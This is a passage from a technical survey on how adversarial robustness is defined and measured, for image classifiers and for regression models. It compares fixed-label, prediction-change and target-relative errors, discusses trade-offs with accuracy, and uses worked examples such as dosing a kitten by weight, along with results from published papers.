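In a further series of networks trained at radii from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. This is weaker evidence than the result for the certified network, because people relabelled few of the images at radius 0.3. In Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 results, the ordinary network did no better than the adversarially trained one. It scored 54% against 56% for the pixel limit, and both scored 0% at radius 0.3.

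A network can ignore changes that matter to people and still do well on the test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by the narrowness of MNIST, whose digits are all centred and upright. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4, although it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

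### Three definitions of failure

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts definitions of robustness by whether they compare the prediction at the changed input x′ with the prediction at x, the correct label of x or the correct label of x′. Let f be the classifier and f* the target function, which gives the correct label of every input.

| Definition | The classifier fails at x if some x′ within ε has | What one must know to check it |
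|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | The classifier |
| Fixed label | f(x′) ≠ f*(x) | The classifier and the correct label of x |
| Target-relative | f(x′) ≠ f*(x′) | The classifier and the correct label of every x′ |

Local input stability is the prediction-change definition. Robust accuracy uses the fixed-label definition, which Diochnos and colleagues call "corrupted instance" and Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (*On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, 2019) call "constant in the ball". The two groups call the target-relative definition "error region" and "exact in the ball", respectively.

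The definitions differ on the threshold task from the first section. Suppose the correct label is "high" at 0.5 and above, and let ε = 0.05.

| Classifier and input | Prediction change | Fixed label | Target-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5, x = 0.52 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Always "low", x = 0.46 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Always "low", x = 0.80 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The threshold classifier labels every input correctly, but it fails two of the definitions at 0.52. The constant classifier satisfies the same two at 0.46, even though it mislabels 0.51, which is within the radius.

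If the classifier is correct at x, the prediction-change and fixed-label definitions agree. If the correct label is the same throughout the ball, the fixed-label and target-relative definitions agree. All three agree when both conditions hold, and Diochnos and colleagues give the example of photographs changed in ways people can't see. Szegedy and colleagues relied on the second condition in 2013 as a premise about object categories.

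Without these conditions, the definitions can give very different measures of robustness. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that output "yes" only if certain switches are all on. Suppose each of 20 switches is on or off with equal probability. The correct answer is "yes" when switches 1 and 2 are on, but the classifier has learned to require all 20. It looks robust because changing its prediction usually means turning on every switch that is off, which takes about 10 flips on average. Causing an error takes only about one flip on average, because once switches 1 and 2 are on, the correct answer is "yes" but the classifier still outputs "no".

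Gourdeau and colleagues give an even more extreme case, in which the correct label depends on whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Flipping any one bit changes the correct label, so a perfect classifier fails the fixed-label definition at every input once the radius allows one flip. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), when the radius is so large that the ball contains every possible input, the best classifier is the constant function under the fixed-label definition and the target function under the target-relative one. Requiring accuracy therefore rules out the constant classifier only while the radius is small enough.

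The target-relative definition is closer to what people want from a robust classifier, but it is much harder to use. A data set gives the correct label only for x, not for the points around it, which is why Tramèr and colleagues needed 40 people to label the others. The definition may also require something that can't be learned from the data. In an example from Gourdeau and colleagues, two features are always equal in the data and the correct label depends on only one of them. No amount of data reveals which one, but a classifier has to use the right one to label inputs correctly after an attacker changes a single feature. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) still adopts the target-relative definition, because its learning problems have many inputs near the decision boundary, where the correct label changes.

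### Are the classes far enough apart?

Whether the choice of definition matters for real images depends on how close images of different classes are to each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured this distance in four data sets, using the ℓ∞ norm, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). If two images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, the balls of radius ε around them don't overlap.

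| Data set | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The training figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

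Yang and colleagues prove that if all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct and stable on all of them at radius r. This classifier assigns each input the class of the nearest image in the data. An image in the data is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other class. After a change of size r, it is at most r from its own class and at least r from any other, so its own class is still the closest, apart from a possible tie at exactly r. Dividing the distances to each class by r gives scores with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.

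This proves that such a classifier exists, but building it would require having every image that could occur in each class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only finite data sets and that closer pairs may exist outside them. They argue that such pairs must be rare, because the test sets contain none.

Separation between classes only partly answers the objection from edited digits. Some MNIST training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, so their balls overlap at any radius above about 0.37, and the certified radius of 0.4 was too large even by this measure. At 0.3, the balls don't overlap, yet people still relabelled about a quarter of the hand-edited digits. Those edited images aren't in the data set, so they don't affect the measured distances between classes. Separation therefore shows that a classifier can satisfy the fixed-label definition on the data, but not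 whether it can satisfy the target-relative definition.

For colour photographs, the radii in common use look safer. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10 and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. Both are more than three times the usual radius of 8/255. On ImageNet, they cite a change of 16/255 that made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is an ImageNet class.

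### Must a stable classifier be less accurate?

Classifiers trained for stability are usually less accurate on clean images. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues argued that this trade-off may be inevitable. They describe data with one strong feature, which usually equals the correct label (1 or −1), and many weak features, whose averages differ slightly between the classes.

For example, suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time. Each of 100 weak features has an average of 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the 100 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker can reverse that sign by shifting every feature by 0.6, which lowers accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays 95% accurate under the same attack, because a shift of 0.6 can't turn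 1 into −1. Any classifier that is more than 95% accurate without an attack has to use the weak features, which the attacker can reverse.

TRADES, a training method from the same year, builds a trade-off into its loss:

loss at x + β · (largest difference between the outputs at x and x′, for x′ within ε)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards stability. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so a constant classifier would reduce it to zero. A larger β gives more weight to stability relative to accuracy.

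Yang and colleagues reply that the trade-off is inevitable only if the classes overlap or lie very close together, as the bell curves of the weak features do. The classes in the image data sets they measured are farther apart, so they blame the training methods. TRADES and adversarial training produced some of the smoothest and most stable networks in their tests, but these networks did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout to TRADES narrowed this gap and improved test accuracy with and without an attack.

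Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, suggest that a classifier that is both accurate and stable may exist but take far more data to learn than one that is only accurate. In their example, each input has several large features equal to 1 or −1 and one tiny feature. The sign of the tiny feature always gives the correct label, so a classifier that reads it is perfectly accurate, but a tiny attack can erase it. The large features also determine the label, but the rule has no pattern, so a classifier can learn it only by seeing every combination.

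With 1,000 training examples, Prach and Lampert's construction uses 16 large features, which have 65,536 combinations. The examples cover at most 1.5% of these, and the learner has to guess the rest. Prach and Lampert prove that no learning method can average more than 51% accuracy under attack in this setting, although a perfectly accurate and stable classifier exists.

They also prove that 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples always suffice if the inputs are bounded, each input has d values, and a classifier with an ℓ∞ margin of δ exists. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 8/255, that number has more than 4,600 digits. It is only an upper bound, and real images have far more structure than the artificial rule. Still, Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the effect in CIFAR-10. Because the images hardly vary in some directions, a stable classifier can't use them, yet these directions contain enough information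 for good ordinary accuracy.

Prach and Lampert take human vision as proof that accurate and stable classifiers exist for most image tasks. This is plausible for changes that people can't see, but the edited digits show that people change their answers at some radii. These results support the previous section's suggestion that limited data and training methods account for much of the present loss of accuracy.

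### When smoothness goes too far

In the example with 100 weak features, the attack makes the weak features look typical of the other class. Only the strong feature, which is wrong 5% of the time, still points to the original class. Someone who saw only the changed input and didn't know about the attack should choose the other class. A classifier that switches its answer is therefore following the evidence, although the fixed-label definition counts the switch as an error.

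Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, make a general argument of this kind. Let p*(x) be the true probabilities of the labels at x, p(x) the model's probabilities and D a distance between two sets of probabilities. Adversarial training in effect minimises the first of these errors, and they propose the second, which they call the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

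fixed-label error = average over x of max D(p*(x), p(x′))

SCORE = average over x of max D(p*(x′), p(x′))

Both errors take the maximum over all x′ within ε of x. The fixed-label error pushes the model to give the same probabilities at all these points, which Pang and colleagues call "an overcorrection towards smoothness". SCORE lets the model's probabilities change with the true probabilities.

Suppose the true probability of "high" is 0.6 at x and ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 within the ball, and D is the difference in that probability. A model that returns the true probabilities has a fixed-label error of 0.1 at x, while a model that returns 0.6 throughout the ball has an error of 0. Under SCORE, the first model's error is 0 and the second's is 0.1. Pang and colleagues consider it a paradox that a model that returns the true probabilities isn't optimally robust under the usual definition. In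 a test with one input and 60,000 training examples, a small network trained on the fixed-label error learned probabilities that differed clearly from the true ones, while one trained on SCORE nearly matched them.

How far the two errors can differ depends on how much the true probabilities change. Let C be the average over x of max D(p*(x), p*(x′)). If D obeys the triangle inequality, going from p*(x′) to p(x′) by way of p*(x) can't be shorter than going directly, which gives

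|fixed-label error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ fixed-label error + C

Reducing a large fixed-label error therefore also limits SCORE. But once the fixed-label error is below C, SCORE can't be zero, and reducing the error further raises the lower bound on SCORE. In the one-input test, C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when the fixed-label error fell to roughly that value.

For real images, nobody knows the true probabilities at every x′, so Pang and colleagues couldn't minimise SCORE directly. Instead, they minimised the fixed-label error, using a squared distance in place of the usual KL divergence, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality. This improved existing training methods, and their networks ranked among the best on the *RobustBench* leaderboards of the time. But those leaderboards also score changed images against their original labels, so these results aren't evidence that the networks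 follow changes in the correct label. If the true probabilities hardly change within 8/255, C is close to 0, the two errors are almost equal, and the overcorrection can explain little of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10.

### Which changes should count as small?

Many of these difficulties arise because a norm doesn't measure how similar two inputs seem to a person. Jacobsen and colleagues show a photograph of a tennis ball and two changed versions. One adds almost invisible noise with an ℓ2 size of 24.3, and the other replaces the ball with a strawberry through a smaller change of 23.2. Any ℓ2 radius large enough to include the noise therefore also includes the strawberry. Both changes are far larger than the ℓ2 radius of 1 at which researchers now certify ImageNet classifiers, but the problem would return if certificates grew to that size.

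A better distance would always place two inputs of the same class closer together than two inputs of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could take one labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of the nearest example. Researchers therefore have to use distances that capture only part of what matters for the classification.

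One option is to measure changes to the scene instead of the pixels. Dreossi and colleagues give a general definition that leaves the distance and the set of allowed inputs open. They also describe work that changes an abstract description of a scene, such as the positions of objects, and then renders it as a picture. In that work, a changed picture counts as a failure only if it causes the whole system, such as a vehicle, to violate its specification.

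Comparing texts position by position is a poor way to measure how much they differ. Adding one letter at the start of "robust" gives "xrobust", which differs from it at every position. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, which here is 1. Randomized smoothing can also certify classifiers for edit distance. But a small edit can still change the meaning, since adding one word turns "the film was good" into "the film was not good".

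In other tasks, large changes to the input may be harmless or may require a particular change in the output. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts a path from drone footage. If the footage rotates, the predicted path should rotate with it, so a model that kept the same path would be stable but wrong.

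They first change the input distance to measure how far apart two inputs are after the best possible alignment. A molecule and a rotated copy of it are then at distance 0. For networks of nodes and links, where the numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, this distance is the number of links one must add or remove to make the two networks the same. The suitable alignments depend on the task. Allowing rotations is harmless when a program marks cell nuclei in an image, but in digit recognition it would put a 6 and a 9 at distance 0.

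They then undo the rotation in the output before comparing it with the original. For every small change from x to x′ and every rotation g, they require

d(f(x), g⁻¹f(g x′)) ≤ δ

where g⁻¹ is the reverse rotation and d is the output distance. If a path heads towards the point (1, 0) and the footage turns by 90 degrees, the new path should head towards (0, 1). The two points are √2 apart, but turning the second one back gives (1, 0), so the model passes. Here nobody has to label the rotated inputs by hand, because the rule for how the correct output changes is part of the task.

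Schuchardt and colleagues show that ordinary certificates remain useful under this definition. If a model's design guarantees that its output rotates with its input, g⁻¹f(g x′) always equals f(x′). A certificate for small changes to one input then also covers every rotated copy of those changed inputs.

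## Does the definition carry over to regression?

Local input stability extends easily to regression models by requiring the output to stay within the tolerance δ instead of keeping its label. It is harder to tell whether a model that meets this condition is robust, because in regression the correct output usually changes when the input does.

### Close inputs, close outputs

Several groups of researchers define a robust regression model as one that gives close outputs for close inputs. Einziger and colleagues treat this as the same idea as stability for classifiers, and the two cases differ very little in the models they study. A gradient-boosted regressor adds up the outputs of many decision trees. A gradient-boosted classifier computes one such sum for each class and returns the class with the largest sum. To test either model, a program searches the ball around x for a counterexample,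 which is an input with a different label for the classifier, or an input whose output differs by δ or more for the regressor. The search is otherwise the same. The outputs of decision trees can jump between nearby inputs, which the definition permits as long as the total change stays below δ.

In *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020) propose a version without a separate tolerance. They estimate the range of outputs that a neural network can produce from a ball of inputs and call the network robust if this range is no wider than the range of each input. For example, if the input can vary between 0.9 and 1.1, the output may vary by at most 0.2. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) train networks with a loss that encourages close predictions for close inputs.

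*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) extends adversarial examples to regression in the same way: the attacker looks for the small input change that moves the output furthest. One of its tasks is adding colour to images. The correct colours are generally unknown, so the attack assumes that the model's original output is approximately right.

Stability is worth wanting in regression because a low average error doesn't guarantee it. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, describe a case in which the correct output is 0 for every input between 0 and 1. Suppose a model returns 0 everywhere except at many isolated, evenly spaced points, where it returns 1. Its average error is 0, because isolated points take up no length. But if the points are closer together than ε, every ball contains one of them, and the output can change by 1 near every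 input. Ordinary testing would probably miss these errors, while a stability test with any tolerance below 1 would reveal them. A neural network with continuous outputs can't have isolated errors, but it can have narrow spikes, which have almost the same effect.

### No margin

A classifier's scores can change without changing its label, as long as some margin remains. A regression model's output is itself the answer, so any change in the output changes the answer. Yu and colleagues observe that regression tasks have no natural margins, and Kopetzki and Günnemann write that regression has no equivalent of the definition for classifiers. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label, but for a regression model somebody has to decide how large a change in the output matters.

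Attias and Hanneke (2024), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*, study two scores for a whole data set, both based on the largest error an attacker can cause near each input. One is the average of these errors, or of the errors raised to a power. The other is the share of inputs at which the error reaches a chosen cutoff, which is the closest thing in regression to the share of inputs that fail a test of robust accuracy.

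Two models can have the same average worst-case error but fail on different numbers of inputs at a given cutoff. Suppose model A has a worst error of 0.4 near each of ten inputs, while model B has no error near nine of them and an error of 4 near the tenth. Both average 0.4. With a cutoff of 0.5, A fails on no inputs and B fails on one. With a cutoff of 0.3, A fails on all ten and B still fails on one. This can happen because a regression model can have a small error near every input, as A does, whereas a classifier's answer is either right or wrong.

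### The tolerance depends on the units

The tolerance and the Lipschitz constant both depend on the units of the model's output. If a model returns centimetres instead of metres, a tolerance of 0.2 becomes 20 and a Lipschitz constant of 3 becomes 300. Input units cause a similar problem because researchers often use one ε for all inputs. If one input is an age in years and another is an income in euros, an ε of 1 allows a change of one year in age and one euro in income.

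Kopetzki and Günnemann avoid this problem by standardizing the data, which means subtracting each quantity's average and dividing by its standard deviation. An output change of 1 then equals one standard deviation of the outputs in the data. This removes the units, but comparing the output range with the input range still isn't fair.

If the data has no noise and the correct output is a linear function of a single input, the slope after standardizing is always 1 or −1. The true function therefore only just passes Kopetzki and Günnemann's test, whether its original slope was 3 or 3,000. If the correct output is instead the sum of five independent inputs that matter equally, each has a standardized weight of 1/√5, or about 0.45. When all five rise by ε, the output rises by 5 × 0.45 × ε, or about 2.2ε. The true function then fails the test, and a model can pass only if it is flatter than the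 true function.

This may help to explain why test error rose when Kopetzki and Günnemann added a training penalty for output ranges wider than the input range. The error grew by half, from 0.12 to 0.18, on a data set about aerofoil noise with five inputs, and from 0.20 to 0.24 on one about abalone. They nevertheless report no significant loss of accuracy. The calculation doesn't show how much of the increase comes from this effect, because inputs in real data are rarely independent or equally important.

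### Three quantities

A more serious difficulty, which careful choices of units and tolerance don't solve, is that the correct output may change with the input. For classifiers, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) handles this by counting an input change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same. In regression, this rule would exclude almost every input change. If the target function is f*(x) = 10x, every change to x alters the correct output, so no change could count as adversarial, and a model that was right at x but wildly wrong at nearby inputs would count as robust at x.

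A definition for regression therefore has to state what the output at the changed input x′ should be compared with. There are three candidates, and each gives a quantity to maximise over all x′ within ε of x:

| Quantity | Formula | Compares the output at x′ with |
|---|---|---|
| Output change | max \|f(x′) − f(x)\| | The model's output at x |
| Fixed-label error | max \|f(x′) − y\| | The correct output at x |
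| Target-relative error | max \|f(x′) − f*(x′)\| | The correct output at x′ |

These match the three definitions of classifier failure that Diochnos and colleagues distinguish. A model is (ε, δ)-robust at x if its output changes by at most δ.

Attias and Hanneke use the fixed-label error, which judges the model's output by the correct answer for x even though the model receives only x′. They contrast this with work that compares the model's output at x′ with the best available function's output at x′. If the best available function is the target function, that comparison gives the target-relative error.

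Recorded outputs often contain noise, in which case y differs from f*(x). According to Peng and Yang, using y instead of f*(x) raises the average fixed-label error by no more than the average size of the noise. The examples below have no noise, so y = f*(x).

### The right dose for a kitten

Suppose a vet gives a drug at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The target function is f*(x) = 10x, where x is the weight in kilograms. A kitten weighs 1 kilogram, so the correct dose is 10 milligrams. With ε = 0.1, the changed weight can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 kilograms, so the correct dose ranges from 9 to 11 milligrams.

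| Model | Output change | Fixed-label error | Target-relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 5x + 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10x (the true function) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model that always returns 10 ignores the kitten's weight, yet its output change and fixed-label error are both 0. The true function does worse on both measures, but it is the only model in the table with a target-relative error of 0. The model 5x + 5 falls between these two, scoring 0.5 on every measure. The model that always returns 12 shows how output change differs from fixed-label error, because its output never changes but is 2 milligrams too high.

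The true function can fail a stability test even when ε is small. With a tolerance of 0.5 milligrams, the true dosing rule is unstable at every weight whenever ε exceeds 0.05 kilograms.

### Corrupted reading or changed case

The choice between the fixed-label error and the target-relative error depends on what the input change represents. Suppose the input rises from 1 to 1.1. If the scales are wrong and the kitten still weighs 1 kilogram, the correct dose is still 10 milligrams. The constant gives that dose, while the true function gives 1 milligram too much. The fixed-label error is the right measure for a corrupted reading like this. If the kitten has gained weight, the correct dose is 11 milligrams, and the constant gives 1 milligram too little. This is a changed case, so the target-relative error is the right measure.

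No model can be right in both situations, because the input is 1.1 each time but the correct answers differ. More training or a better network doesn't help unless the model also gets information about the scales, such as a second measurement.

Peng and Yang describe two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker changes the input, but the output to be predicted stays the same. In the other, the attacker changes which inputs occur, and the outputs change with them according to the same relation as before.

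Sensor noise, a different camera lens and different lighting corrupt the image but leave the objects where they are. Between one video frame and the next, the objects themselves have usually moved. This hardly matters for a classifier that recognises cars, since the correct label stays the same. But for a regression model that estimates the distance to the car ahead, the correct output differs from frame to frame, and a constant output would be dangerous.

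A regression model's prediction should change in response to some deliberate input changes but not others. Suppose a model estimates how much a loan applicant can repay. If the applicant overstates their income to get the loan, the estimate should stay the same, because their actual income hasn't changed. If they take a better-paid job to get the loan, the estimate should reflect their new income.

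Researchers often use the fixed label because data sets for regression, like those for classification, rarely give the correct output at x′. The exception is when a model serves as a fast substitute for a slow simulation, since its developers can also run the simulation at x′. But a missing label is not evidence that x′ is a corrupted reading of the same case. If the case itself has changed, a fixed-label test penalises a model for predicting the new output correctly.

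### One kitten and all kittens

The kitten example makes fixed-label error look like a worse measure than it is, because the model that always returns 10 milligrams does well only near one weight. For a 2-kilogram kitten, the correct dose is 20 milligrams, so that model has a fixed-label error of 10, while the true function still has an error of 1.

Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, work out which model has the smallest worst fixed-label error over all inputs. They start from the reading instead of the true input. Suppose the scales show 1 kilogram and can be wrong by up to 0.1. The true weight is between 0.9 and 1.1, so the correct dose is between 9 and 11. The safest answer is the midpoint, 10, which is wrong by at most 1. In the same way, the safest answer for any other reading is 10 times the reading, which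 is the true function. So even if every change is a corrupted reading, no model has a smaller worst error than the true function across the whole range of weights.

In general, the best output for a reading is the midpoint between the highest and lowest correct outputs for the inputs that could have produced it. The unavoidable error is half the largest gap between those two values across all readings. If the target function has Lipschitz constant L, this error is at most Lε.

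The midpoint can differ slightly from the true function. For f*(x) = x² and a reading of 1, the correct output is between 0.81 and 1.21. The midpoint is 1.01, with a worst error of 0.20, while the true function returns 1, with a worst error of 0.21. The two also differ at the ends of the range. If no kitten weighs more than 2 kilograms, a reading of 2 means a true weight between 1.9 and 2, so the best dose is 19.5 milligrams instead of 20.

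A constant model's output change is 0 at every input, so stability favors ignoring the weight altogether. The fixed-label error differs because it favors ignoring the weight at 1 kilogram but penalizes it over the full range.

Some flattening helps if the errors in the readings are random instead of the worst possible. Suppose kittens' weights are normally distributed with an average of 1 kilogram and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the scales' errors are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A high reading is then partly due to a heavy kitten and partly to the scales. The estimate of the weight with the lowest average squared error is only 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.1²) = 80% of the way from 1 kilogram to the reading. For a reading of 1.1 kilograms, this gives a weight of 1.08 kilograms and a dose of 10.8 milligrams. The best model therefore has a slope of 8, between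 the constant model's 0 and the true function's 10. If the scales were perfect, the same flattening would only add error.

Corrupted readings also limit how far extra data can reduce the error. Peng and Yang calculate how fast the average fixed-label error can fall for the hardest target functions of a given smoothness. With one input, a Lipschitz target and n training examples, the best possible method has an error of order ε + n^(−1/3). Raising n from a thousand to a million shrinks n^(−1/3) from 0.1 to 0.01 but leaves ε unchanged. Once ε is the larger term, better scales help more than more examples.

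### When stability is enough

Two numbers determine how far apart the three quantities can be. Let e be the model's error at the original input, |f(x) − f*(x)|, and let M be the target's largest change within the ball, the maximum of |f*(x′) − f*(x)| over x′ in the ball.

Output change compares f(x′) with f(x), and fixed-label error compares it with f*(x). Since f(x) and f*(x) are a distance e apart, the two quantities differ by at most e. As with Pang and colleagues' two errors for classifiers, fixed-label error and target-relative error differ by at most the target's own change, M. Together, this gives

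target-relative error ≤ output change + e + M

For the model that always returns 12, the right-hand side is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, which equals its target-relative error. For the true function, the right-hand side is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, although the target-relative error is 0. A small total guarantees that the model is accurate throughout the ball, but a model with a large total may still be accurate.

The inequality shows that stability is enough when the model is accurate at x and the correct output hardly changes within the ball. In image classification, the correct output doesn't change at all, because small changes to the image are assumed to preserve its category. In regression, it usually changes, but perhaps too little to matter. Suppose the vet is concerned with changes of up to 5 grams, so that ε = 0.005 and M = 0.05 milligrams. If a model is wrong by 0.1 milligrams at x and its output changes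 by at most 0.1 milligrams within the ball, its error is at most 0.25 milligrams anywhere in the ball. If an error of that size is harmless, the stability test is sufficient.

Each term needs a different kind of evidence. A certificate can bound the output change without using any correct answers, and a test set gives the error at x. The target's change can't be computed from the model, so it has to come from knowledge of the task, such as the rule of 10 milligrams per kilogram.

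Training a model to be both accurate and stable is also close to training it on the assumption that every small input change is a corrupted reading. Peng and Yang show this for squared errors. Let S be the average squared error at the original inputs plus the average of the largest squared output change near them. Apart from a constant for the noise in the data, the TRADES method would minimise S in regression if it gave both parts equal weight. Peng and Yang prove that the average squared fixed-label error is always between S/5 and 2S, so neither can be small unless the other is. Developers who train this way but expect the cases themselves to change are making the wrong assumption.

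### When stability conflicts with accuracy

Suppose a model's output is within τ of the correct output at both x and x′. The two correct outputs are |f*(x′) − f*(x)| apart. The model can close this gap by at most τ at each end, so

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≥ |f*(x′) − f*(x)| − 2τ

For the kitten, let τ = 0.2 milligrams and x′ = 1.1 kilograms. The correct dose rises by 1 milligram, so the output of a model that is accurate to within 0.2 milligrams at both weights must rise by at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 milligrams. For example, it could return 10.2 milligrams at 1 kilogram and 10.8 at 1.1. Any tolerance below 0.6 milligrams rules out every such model.

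If the model also has to be accurate at 0.9 kilograms, the conflict begins at a higher tolerance. Its output is then at most 9.2 at 0.9 kilograms and at least 10.8 at 1.1. The two outputs are at least 1.6 apart, so the output at 1 kilogram differs from one of them by at least 0.8. With a tolerance of 0.5, the model's error is at least 0.5 milligrams at one end of the ball or the other. The model 5x + 5 achieves this minimum.

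A classifier can be both correct and perfectly stable except near the boundaries between the true classes, so this kind of conflict occurs only there. In regression, it can occur wherever the correct output varies. With f*(x) = 10x, it occurs at every weight, so testing on different kittens wouldn't avoid it.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit. If a model is within τ of the correct output throughout the ball, its output can't change by more than M + 2τ, which is 1.4 milligrams here. A model whose output changes by more than this must be wrong by more than 0.2 milligrams somewhere in the ball, even if every change to the input is a real change in weight. A stability test with a tolerance of 1.4 milligrams can detect spikes like those in Peng and Yang's example without rejecting any accurate model, but the model that always returns 10 would also pass. The tolerance has to grow with M,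 so the test is less sensitive where the correct output is steep and detects very little where the correct output jumps.

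## What happens when regression models are trained to be stable?

A stability test for a regression model needs a tolerance that grows with the change in the target. Training raises the same difficulty, because a penalty on output changes has to allow for changes in the correct output. Nguyen and Raff (2018) made this point in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, when few researchers had studied attacks on regression networks. They noted that the defences then available for classifiers were designed to prevent any change in the output, but that in regression "we must expect some change in response for any change in the input".

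### A penalty that flattens the model

The simplest way to train for stability is to add a penalty for output changes near each training input x:

squared error at x + λ · average of (f(x′) − f(x))² over random x′ within ε of x

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. TRADES penalises the largest change in the model's output within the ball, while this version penalises the average change, which can be estimated by sampling. As with TRADES, only the error term keeps the model from giving the same output for every input.

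In the dosing example, the penalty makes the model underestimate how much the dose should rise with weight. For the same kittens as before (average weight 1 kilogram, standard deviation 0.2) and ε = 0.1, the straight-line model with the lowest total has a slope of 9.2 if λ = 1 and 5.5 if λ = 10, instead of the correct 10. With λ = 10, a kitten of 1.4 kilograms gets 12.2 milligrams instead of 14. The data contains no noise, so the penalty causes the whole error.

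When the model is a straight line, this penalty is the one used in ridge regression, also known as Tikhonov regularization. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) calls the connection between ridge regression and adversarial training of linear models well established. A more flexible model would lose the most accuracy where the target is steepest, because the penalty grows with the square of the slope. Nguyen and Raff call such a penalty "over-zealous" when the model is already flatter than the target, because it then moves the model further from the target.

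### Using the nearest neighbour as a guide

Ideally, training would penalise a change in the model's output only if it exceeded the change in the correct output. Nobody knows the correct output at x′, so Nguyen and Raff estimate the acceptable change from the training data. For each training input xᵢ, they find the nearest other training input xⱼ and take the difference between the two recorded outputs, |yᵢ − yⱼ|, as a threshold. Writing c for the change f(x′) − f(xᵢ), the penalty is

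average over x′ of { c² if |c| > |yᵢ − yⱼ|, and 0 otherwise }

where x′ ranges over a ball around xᵢ with radius k‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖. The radius depends on the distance to the neighbour because a threshold taken from a close neighbour says little about points much further away. The constant k scales it.

Suppose the nearest neighbour of a 1-kilogram kitten weighs 1.2 kilograms. Their doses are 10 and 12 milligrams, so the threshold is 2 milligrams. With k = 1, the ball has a radius of 0.2 kilograms. The true function changes by at most 2 milligrams inside the ball, so it receives no penalty, but a model with a narrow spike of 5 milligrams there is penalised.

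The estimate can still be wrong. With k = 2, the ball extends to 0.4 kilograms, where the correct dose differs by 4 milligrams, so the penalty again applies to the true function. Nguyen and Raff searched values of k from 0.5 to 8. With several inputs, the nearest neighbour may also differ only in an input that doesn't affect the dose. Suppose the model receives each kitten's age as well as its weight. If the nearest neighbour has the same weight but a different age, the threshold is 0 and any response to weight counts as excessive.

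Nguyen and Raff connect their method to local Lipschitz constants. The threshold and radius together act as a rough local limit on the slope, estimated separately at each training input.

### Results on six tasks

Nguyen and Raff tested the neighbour penalty on five public data sets, one of which has two outputs. Each network had one hidden layer with as many units as there were inputs. The attacker could change each normalized input by up to 0.1 (an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1) and used ten steps of projected gradient descent. The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over six training runs, first on unchanged test inputs and then under attack.

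| Quantity to predict | No defence | Neighbour penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, in thousands of dollars | 14.7 → 48.9 | 14.8 → 25.0 | 13.2 → 37.3 |
| Murders in a community | 1,840 → 2,010 | 252 → 287 | 1,760 → 1,910 |
| Position of a CT slice in the body | 94 → 522 | 145 → 321 | 102 → 376 |
| Risk score of a program (malware data) | 0.067 → 0.322 | 0.062 → 0.251 | 0.072 → 0.157 |
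| Decay of a ship's compressor | 0.0003 → 0.0173 | 0.0003 → 0.0118 | 0.0004 → 0.0142 |
| Decay of a ship's turbine | 0.0001 → 0.0132 | 0.0002 → 0.0127 | 0.0002 → 0.0133 |

The neighbour penalty succeeded most clearly on the Boston data, where it halved the error under attack and barely changed the error on unchanged inputs. In dollars, the typical error under attack fell from about 7,000 to 5,000. On the CT slices, the penalty also reduced the error under attack, but the error on unchanged inputs rose by half. That error varied a lot between training runs.

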